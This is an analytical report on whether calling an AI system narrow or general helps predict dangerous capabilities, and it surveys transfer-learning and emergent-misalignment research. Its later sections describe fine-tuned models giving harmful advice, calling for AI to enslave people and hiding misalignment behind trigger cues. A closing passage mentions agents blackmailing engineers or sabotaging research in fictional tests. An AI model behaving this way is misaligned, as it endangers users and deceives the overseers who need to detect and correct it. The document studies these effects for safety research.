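# Does the distinction between narrow and general AI help predict dangerous capabilities?

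## What do "narrow" and "general" mean, and what would count as predicting danger?

A narrow, or specialised, artificial intelligence (AI) system performs well only on one task or in one field, such as chess. A general system performs well across many unrelated tasks; the language models behind chatbots can write an essay, translate it and then debug a program. The difference is one of degree. A short entry on GreaterWrong, a discussion site, places language models partway along the scale because text is a large domain.

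Much writing on AI safety associates danger with general AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes) as risks of general-purpose AI. Some laws make a similar distinction. *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, argues instead that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs only a model with powerful biological abilities, though it grants that loss of control does depend on artificial general intelligence.

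The disagreement is about how well someone can predict a system's danger from being told that it is narrow or general. That depends on what the speaker means by those words and on what counts as danger.

### Where the words come from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 article on military technology. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote the definition: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can stand in almost anywhere that a task would otherwise need human intelligence. A few years later other people invented the phrase again without knowing of Gubrud's article. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, tells the story. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought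 too controversial, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, suggested AGI instead. (Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, put this in 2001.)

"Narrow AI" seems to come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel (2007) recalled picking up the term from him, and *Embodied Intelligence* (2025), a review article, dates Kurzweil's use to 2005. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of Pennachin and Goertzel's book, applies the term to programs that show intelligence in "one or another specialized area", such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving. It describes an AGI as a system that would solve complex problems in many domains and also control itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". That definition ties breadth to autonomy, which is awkward for assessing danger because a program can do many things and still act only on request.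 Later authors treat autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. Pennachin and Goertzel were more careful about breadth itself, pointing out that human intelligence is not all that general either. They noted that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract, but much better when the same problem comes up in a familiar social setting.

Kurzweil contrasted "narrow" AI with "strong" AI. Goertzel disliked the pairing because "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) had used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has a mind, and "weak AI" for the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. To argue against strong AI, Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The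 person's answers could pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them.

Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI doesn't depend on breadth. His chief target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying had eaten it. Most people would now call that program narrow, yet the claim that it understood the stories was a strong-AI claim. Strong AI also implies that chess computers really play chess intelligently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. And a system that could do every job on earth might, if Searle is right, understand nothing. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) criticizes writers for mixing the terms up, but itself glosses narrow AI as "weak"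 and general AI as "strong", and includes consciousness and emotions among the supposed traits of general AI. Predicting harm doesn't require an answer to Searle's question, because malicious code does the same damage whether or not the program that wrote it understood anything.

### Four senses of "narrow"

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses a broad body of data. At this stage, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and the training process rewards success. Post-training is the work that follows pretraining. Recent gains in ability come increasingly from refining models for specific tasks at that stage, according to heise online's news report *AI Safety Report 2026*. An agent is a model that plans and acts over many steps,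 using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

The word "narrow" can refer to at least four features of an AI system: training data that come from one field, the training objective (the one quantity that training pushes the model to improve), the range of tasks the finished system can do, or the use somebody puts it to. A system is often narrow in one of these senses but not in another, as a comparison of four systems shows. Two are from DeepMind. AlphaZero learnt chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The other two are a large language model and a coding agent that runs on such a model.

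| System | Training data | Training objective | Range of tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Narrow: its own games | Narrow: win the game | Narrow: one board game per trained network | Narrow: play and analysis |
| AlphaFold | Narrow: protein sequences and structures | Narrow: predict the shape | Narrow: one task | Fairly broad: many kinds of biological and medical research |
| Language model | Broad: text on almost every subject | Narrow: predict the next piece of text | Broad | Varies: anything from open-ended chat to a single help desk |
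| Coding agent | Broad, with extra code | Narrow at each stage: predict text, then produce working code | Usually broad | Narrow: software work |

Only AlphaZero is narrow in every sense, and even that needs some qualification. DeepMind's learning method worked for three games, although each game needed its own training. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) counts AlphaZero as narrow because its skill came from more than five million games of self-play and it could not apply what it had learnt to another field.

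A language model is hard to classify by its objective. Its pretraining objective is about as simple as AlphaZero's, but the text it has to predict includes law, chemistry, jokes and computer code, so lowering the prediction error takes some competence in all of them. A coding agent is hard to classify for a different reason: a company can truthfully sell it as a specialised tool, even though the underlying model can usually still answer questions about medicine or tax. A firm that promises to build "only narrow AI" could therefore keep its promise in one sense of "narrow" and break it in another.

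Range of tasks bears most directly on danger, because a system can do harm only with abilities it has, so it makes sense to reserve "narrow" and "general", used without a qualifier, for that meaning. But it is also the hardest of the four to determine in advance. The developer chooses the data and the objective and can write them down, but has to test the system to find its range of tasks.

People use these terms even more loosely than this suggests. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph, Kriuk (2026) calls a system narrow as long as people must make many of its design choices, and concludes that enlarging language models yields only "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk grants that such models write poetry, summarise law and explain thermodynamics. This definition is eccentric and has little bearing on harm, but it shows that "narrow" can mean something quite different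 from what it means in a safety proposal.

### Breadth and depth: the Levels of AGI grid

The best-known attempt to clarify these terms comes from Google DeepMind. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually known as "Levels of AGI", reviews nine existing definitions of AGI and finds that people conflate performance with generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people who have the relevant skill. (For English writing, the comparison group is adults fluent in English.) Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The paper combines the two in a grid, with example systems as of September 2023. Morris and colleagues describe the placement of these systems as approximate.

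| Level of performance | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through a crowdwork platform |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays and simple code | None in 2023 |
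| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | None in 2023 |

Separating depth from breadth matters a good deal for predicting danger. In 2023 the deepest abilities in the grid all belonged to narrow systems, and the broadest systems were mostly shallow. Breadth alone would then have been a poor warning sign for any harm that requires performance beyond the best human experts, as would depth in one field for any harm that requires many middling skills together. Comparing a weak narrow system with a strong general one can't show whether depth or breadth matters, because the two systems differ in both.

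The grid has gaps, some of which Morris and colleagues admit. They don't specify which tasks a general system must manage, or what proportion of them, though they guess that the proportion should be very high but below 100%. Language models appear in both columns, as Competent in the narrow column for short essays and as Emerging in the general column for all tasks taken together. The generality axis also has only two positions, an objection that *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). That paper proposes five levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are.

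More recently, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the single label with a profile of a system's strengths and weaknesses. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and suggest scoring a system on each by the percentage of a sample of adults it outperforms. They would also test the whole system, including its tools, rather than the model alone. That seems right for predicting danger, since people deploy whole systems, but it makes breadth depend on whatever surrounds the model. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. So whoever labels a system narrow or general should say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

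Morris and colleagues also expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general ones below the Expert level, to stem mostly from what people do with them. They expect many concerns about human extinction to arise only at the top two general levels, where a system that outperforms its operators on many tasks might deceive them. They suggest that the order in which a system gains skills could matter too, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous. The paper gives no data for these conjectures, but they imply that the answer to this report's question may differ between misuse and loss of control.

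### Dangerous capability, propensity and harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause, or substantially help to cause, severe harm. The standard list comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, who wrote with developers of general-purpose models in mind. It has nine entries:

- cyber-offence: finding flaws in computer systems, exploiting them and avoiding detection
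- deception: building believable falsehoods and keeping track of what to withhold
- persuasion and manipulation: shifting people's beliefs, or getting them to act against their usual standards
- political strategy: the planning needed to gain and use political influence
- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, biological weapons included
- long-horizon planning: making and adapting plans with many dependent steps
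- AI development: building or adapting other AI systems that have dangerous abilities
- situational awareness: telling apart training, testing and real use
- self-proliferation: escaping from its local environment, earning money and acquiring computing power to run further systems

Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption of the political order. Their list of dangerous abilities leaves out those that are useful for nearly everything, such as understanding text, although these may well contribute to the danger. They expect the worst cases to involve several listed abilities together, and note that a user, a hired worker or another AI system could supply a missing one.

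The list needs some care as a test of whether generality predicts danger, because a few entries require generality by definition. Shevlane and colleagues describe long-horizon planning as working "within and across many domains" and carrying over to new settings. Self-proliferation requires at least hacking, commerce and system administration. No narrow system could qualify for either. A researcher who scored systems against all nine entries would find that general systems were the dangerous ones partly because of how the list defines danger. Cyber-offence and weapons acquisition are fairer tests, since a system that did nothing else could in principle have either capability.

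Capability is distinct from propensity, which is how likely a system is to use an ability harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues give propensity separate tests, called alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. Capability is also distinct from realised harm. A model that can write working attack code might cause no harm because it refuses every request for the code, because it complies only for a handful of vetted researchers, or because attackers who get the code find that their targets have already repaired the flaw. A system with no dangerous capability can still cause an accident by doing an important job badly. Shevlane and colleagues set incompetence aside, which is reasonable given their purpose, but it means that their list is no guide to accidents.

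Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. For misuse, whether the abilities would suffice seems the right thing to predict, since it does not require guessing who will get access. For loss of control, the prediction also has to cover the model's propensity to cause harm.

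### What a useful predictor must do

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 AI systems, all correctly classified, 950 are narrow and 50 are general. Ten of the narrow systems are dangerous, as are 30 of the general ones.

| Invented numbers | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Narrow | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

A system picked at random has a 4% chance of being dangerous (40 out of 1,000). If we learn that it is narrow, the chance falls to about 1% (10 out of 950), and if we learn that it is general, the chance rises to 60% (30 out of 50). By this measure the label is very informative, since a general system is 57 times as likely to be dangerous as a narrow one.

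A regulator who used the label to decide which systems to inspect would want two other figures. The first is the share of dangerous systems that the rule catches, which here is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The other 10 are narrow, so the regulator would never inspect them. The second is the share of false alarms, meaning the share of flagged systems that are harmless, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Those 20 systems are only about 2% of all the harmless ones, so an opponent of the rule could cite the 40%, a supporter could cite the 2%, and both would be correct. The overall count of correct answers is close to useless, because the label sorts 970 of the 1,000 systems correctly, but declaring every system safe would sort 960 correctly without catching any dangerous ones.

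The share of dangerous systems that the rule catches also depends on how many systems of each kind exist. If narrow systems became ten times as common and stayed equally likely to be dangerous, there would be 9,500 of them, 100 of them dangerous. A general system would still be 57 times as likely to be dangerous, but a rule that covers only general systems would catch just 30 out of 130 dangerous systems, or 23%. Most dangerous systems can therefore be narrow even when general systems are far more likely to be dangerous. The counts also leave out severity. If the ten narrow systems that the rule missed before the increase could each do more damage than all the rest, catching 75% would be a bad result. Misuse, accidents and loss of control would each need a separate table, since a system that is dangerous in one of these ways may be harmless in the others.

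A harder requirement is that the label add something to what a direct test or a simpler measure already provides. Suppose evaluators test all 1,000 systems in the invented example for the dangerous ability itself. The test catches every dangerous system, but it also flags some safe ones. It flags 36 general systems, of which 30 are dangerous, and 12 narrow ones, of which 10 are dangerous. A flagged system then has a five in six chance of being dangerous whether it is general or narrow. Anyone who has seen the test result learns nothing more from the label, even though the label looked like a strong predictor by itself. The label could also add nothing to a cruder measure, such as the amount of computing power used in training, if general systems are dangerous mainly because they are big.

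Real tests are harder than this one because somebody has to think of a dangerous ability before testing for it, and Shevlane and colleagues warn that new models often show abilities their developers did not foresee. The best argument for the label is probably that it could help evaluators decide where to look for abilities nobody has listed. It could also help before a system exists, when there is nothing to test. But at that stage a developer knows only the data and the objective, so they can call the project narrow only in those two senses. The label is then useful only if narrow data and a narrow objective reliably produce a system with a narrow range of tasks.

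## Does training on one task keep a system to that task?

AlphaZero could do only the task it was trained on, but the language models OpenAI was building in the same years could also do other tasks, even though their training objective was just as simple.

### Predicting text and playing Go

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in text from about eight million web pages. Nobody trained it to translate, summarise or answer questions, yet it could do a little of each, mostly badly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) with the same objective on far more text, and gave it 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), up from GPT-2's 1.5 billion. When a user typed in a few worked examples of a new task, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern correctly with no further training.

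This objective rewards every skill that helps predict some of the text. A model needs some geography to predict the word after "The capital of Peru is". When a web page gives a sentence in French and then in English, the best way to predict the English is to translate the French. Predicting the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic.

AlphaZero's training rewarded much less. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, a search procedure used those estimates to find better moves, and the network then learnt from the moves the search chose and from the results of the games. Each kind of game had its own training run, which began with random parameters. The Go network practised on 140 million games, according to *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). None of that practice could have helped the chess network, which accepts only chess positions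 as input and can output only chess moves.

GPT-3 trained on broader data than AlphaZero, but the two also differ in objective and size, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. The objective matters because a spam filter could train on the same web pages as GPT-3 and learn very little from them, since sorting pages into spam and not-spam takes little knowledge of what they say. Size matters because a small language model has room for grammar and common facts but not for much else. Size alone isn't enough, though, because a Go network a hundred times larger would still have learnt only Go.

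### What pretraining is worth: the transfer formula

Hernandez and colleagues, then at OpenAI, separated some of these factors by measuring how much English text helps a model to learn Python, a programming language. They trained language models of many sizes in three ways. Some saw only Python. Others first saw English text and then Python, and a third set began with an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well if it had started from scratch. They called this quantity the effective data transferred, and found that a simple formula fits it:

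D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- α reflects how close the pretraining data are to the target data, with a smaller value meaning closer.
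- β reflects how much a larger model gains. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that it measures how well this type of model generalises on the target data.

For pretraining on text, the estimated values are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or roughly 142 million characters. By this estimate, pretraining on English was worth about 470 times as much Python as the model actually saw. The measured curve shows a factor of about 1,000, so the formula is off by about a factor of two. That is tolerable for a fit that covers more than four orders of magnitude in model size, but the formula is good only for trends and rough estimates.

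Making the model ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by 2.4. Ten times as much Python raises it by only half, so the multiplier falls from about 470 to about 70. General pretraining therefore helps most when specialised data are scarce. It also helps more when the pretraining data are closer to the target task. With the half-code mix, k rises to 210,000 and α falls to 0.096, and the same small model gets the equivalent of about 550 million characters, or about 1,800 times the amount of Python it was fine-tuned on.

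The benefits of size and breadth also depend on each other. With a small, fixed amount of Python to train on, models trained from scratch soon stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving. Someone with only a little data about a dangerous subject should therefore get much better results from fine-tuning a large general model than from training a specialist model from scratch.

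This advantage shrinks when specialised data are plentiful. The formula applies only where a model has at most a tenth of the data it would need to come within 1% of its best performance. When Python data were abundant, small pretrained models ended up worse than small models trained from scratch, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. AlphaZero generated its own games, so it never lacked data and had little to gain from general pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different equation that also includes the amount of pretraining. It splits the error on the target task into a part that more pretraining reduces and a part that only data from the target field can reduce.

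Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer only to Python, and they measured prediction error rather than success at any task. Their formula gives a reason to expect transfer to other fields, but it can't be used to predict which fields will benefit.

### Training on mathematics or code alone

Later experiments came closer to measuring practical ability. Researchers took a general model, trained it further in one field, and tested it in others. In the best-known experiment, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on only mathematics problems.

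They did this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learnt to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. Each score below is the average of four tests. "Other reasoning" covers science questions, programming, planning and medical questions. "Non-reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

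| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the last model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both methods had effects well beyond mathematics, but only imitation damaged the model's everyday abilities. Although the training included no programming, reinforcement learning raised the score on programming problems from 29.7% to 40.6%, while imitation lowered it to 21.9%.

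Huan and colleagues also define a transferability index as the average relative gain in another group of tasks, divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. For non-reasoning tasks, the index is +29.3 with reinforcement learning and −41.2 with imitation. The positive figure is weaker than it looks, because nearly nine-tenths of the gain behind it comes from one conversational test, on which the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of that rise may come from learning to answer in the expected form. When the researchers applied the index to more than 20 existing models, they found that in most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning again did better.

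Several groups have since repeated the comparison. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller Qwen model trained both ways on identical data. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning preserves a more balanced set of skills, but reports only limited gains outside mathematics.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, cast doubt on the claim that training by imitation transfers poorly to other tasks. They reproduced the poor transfer after a single pass through their mathematics data, but when they continued for eight passes, scores in other fields dipped, recovered and ended higher than they began. Programming rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and graduate-level science questions from 44.1% to 63.3%. Training on programming alone also raised the model's score on a hard mathematics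 competition from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics itself.

The same team found transfer even from Countdown, a toy game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on worked solutions to the game raised the larger Qwen model's science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues think that habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end carry over. Weaker models given the same data mostly learnt to write at greater length. Such data is narrow only in its topic, arithmetic, because a large general model wrote the solutions and supplied the way of reasoning.

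The effect also varies a good deal with the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma 3, using the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks they moved in opposite directions. (The Gemma model had already had instruction training and the Qwen model had not, which may be part of the reason.)

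Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning makes the strategies that worked in training more likely and the rest less likely. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs one of the favoured strategies and otherwise declines. They checked this on 240 questions, collecting 16 answers to each from the Qwen model before training and 16 after. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier answers had used, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have found it.

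If this account is right, training in one field mostly redistributes abilities that pretraining had already supplied. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, takes a similar view. It reports that training in mathematics, code and science transfers well because pretraining data cover those fields so heavily, while training in abstract logic, which is rarer in the data, brings minimal benefit elsewhere. These experiments therefore show that narrow training rarely removes existing breadth and sometimes strengthens it, but not that it creates breadth. Knowing that a developer's training data come from one field helps predict the range of a system's abilities if the developer started from scratch, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, but helps much less if they started from a language model.

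### Specialists against generalists

A specialist might still reach a dangerous level of skill first, in which case breadth would be a poor warning sign. Competitive programming allows an unusually clear comparison because contests have fixed problems and automatic marking. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's systems. The first was o1, a general reasoning model. OpenAI then built o1-ioi from it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, was a later general model trained with more reinforcement learning and given no human-designed strategy for programming contests.

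The engineers specialised o1-ioi by giving o1 extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and designing a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs. It ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs whose outputs matched, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants.

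| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score (maximum 600, gold about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not given |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | not given |
| o1-ioi with its full selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, from the 89th percentile of competitors to the 98th. o3, the next general model, then beat the specialist by another 510 points. It had also learned some of the engineers' techniques by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

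This is good evidence that hand-built specialisation can have a short life. It is weaker evidence that generality wins, for a few reasons. o1-ioi was never a narrow system in the way AlphaZero was, since it was a general model with extra training. o3 had the benefit of more training and fresher data. OpenAI also ran it on the olympiad problems after the event, though it checked that they were not in the training data. And calling o3 general describes what it can do, not what OpenAI trained it on, which may well have included a great deal of programming. (People dispute the source of the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the company Anthropic, on much the same grounds.)

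Specialised methods remained useful, however. In October 2025 a team at the chip company NVIDIA reached gold-medal level at that year's olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose parameters anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's purpose-built method of generating, grouping and ranking programs, which is much like the one OpenAI had dropped. A strong general model may not need such a method, but the method can raise a weaker, freely available model to a level it would not otherwise reach. Someone judging danger from the model's general ability alone would underestimate what the model and method can do together.

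Mathematics went through a similar change. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. They solved four of the six, one point short of a gold medal, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and an experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score. Here too the general model had some special preparation, as Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and some advice on tackling olympiad problems.

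In both fields, the specialist led for about a year or less, which is long enough to matter if the skill is dangerous. The systems that overtook the specialists could also do many other things, so a regulator who watched only general systems would have missed the first system with the skill but caught the stronger one that followed.

### Bad behaviour that spreads from one task

Training in one field can change a model's propensities as well as its abilities. Ren and colleagues found that as training on mathematics improved their models' reasoning, the models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after rationalizing them as educational. The effect was much larger when the training solutions included long reasoning than when the researchers had removed it.

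In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a programming task and the reply contained code with a security flaw, without any warning. The resulting models wrote insecure code, GPT-4o about 80% of the time according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. They also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes one answer that suggested a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills, and another, to a request for thoughts on humans and AI, that said AI should enslave people. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

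On a small set of neutral questions, the altered GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The version Nature published in January 2026 adds newer models, with rates up to about 50%, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026).

The controls make the experiment persuasive. Models trained on the same requests with *secure* code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. In another version of the training data, the users said they wanted insecure code for teaching. The replies were identical to those in the main experiment, but the resulting models showed no misalignment on the same tests. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The insecure-code models refused harmful requests much more often than a model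 trained to comply with them, yet gave worse answers to innocent questions. A model can therefore pass a test of refusals and still be misaligned. The number of distinct examples also mattered, and training on only 500 had little effect.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. A judge model then scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100.

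| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered scores the most in every case, although training on secure code also lowered the two Qwen models' scores somewhat. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge on a test covering 57 subjects. So the training changed the models' tendencies far more than their abilities.

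It is less certain how common the effect is. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the widest survey so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions from the same field as the training data. They expressed each change as a fraction of how much worse the model could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible outcome. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for a Mistral model, with no clear relation to size.

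Both extreme results need a caveat. The Mistral model also lost about seven percentage points of general capability, so incompetence may account for some of its score. The Qwen model has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method may have barely reached the relevant parts of it. The insecure-code results are harder to reconcile with the original finding. Averaged over these eight models, training on that data produced a score of zero on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had made standard, though discriminatory answers still shifted on other tests. Answers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks changed least, by no more than 0.176 in any model. Deception increased in every model, although most of them already scored badly on it.

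*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments did induce misalignment, but small features of the training data strongly influenced the results. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Most of that effect depended on a difference in answer length between the two datasets, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. The phenomenon seems real to us because so many groups have produced it, but a single rate such as 20% is specific to the model, dataset and questions used to measure it.

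### Why it spreads

The leading explanation is that during pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from novels, forum arguments and news reports. Someone who secretly plants security flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious in other ways, so a model trained on examples of this may fit them most easily by acting like a malicious character in general.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for this from inside GPT-4o. The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that had become more active after training on bad data. Strengthening one of these, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the models trained on bad data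 behave better.

They also got the effect from training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and from reinforcement learning. Imitation gives a model thousands of detailed examples to copy, but in reinforcement learning a grader only scored the model's answers, giving high marks to bad ones. Those scores were enough to produce the effect, which suggests that the broad pattern was already in the model and easy to bring out.

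Two later studies fit this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning to predict which ones it would answer badly afterward.

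Researchers disagree about the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the problem to the erosion of a model's safety training. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, which is hard to explain if the loss of that training is the main cause. Costa and Vicente propose that the model also gets worse at keeping the characters it plays distinct. They asked models to answer questionnaires as 100 different people, and the answers became more extreme and less consistent after training on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open because each explanation is based on different models and data.

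The accounts that rely on characters or habits from pretraining all suggest that bad training spreads beyond its task only in a system that was general to begin with, however narrow the final training data are. AlphaZero has never read about villains, so it has no broader character for bad training to bring out, and training it to lose at chess would just make it a bad chess player.

Misalignment from narrow training is harder to remove than it first appeared. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such tests can mislead. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate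 was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python code.

Models kept the same hidden fault after further training on as many as 10,000 good conversations. GPT-4.1 also showed the fault after training on data from the "teaching purposes" version of the original experiment, which had seemed harmless. It misbehaved when the test questions included cues from the training requests. The apparent intention behind the examples still matters, but it seems to affect when the model misbehaves as well as whether it does.

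Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, considers the danger low for ordinary users of standard commercial models and higher for companies that fine-tune a model or buy one that somebody else has fine-tuned. Such companies often put users' questions into templates, a kind of cue that can trigger the hidden behaviour.

### Good behaviour spreads too, but not from every kind of training

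If narrow training can make a model behave worse in general, it might also make one behave better. Anthropic tried this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, where a model acting as an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training meant to stop this behavior.

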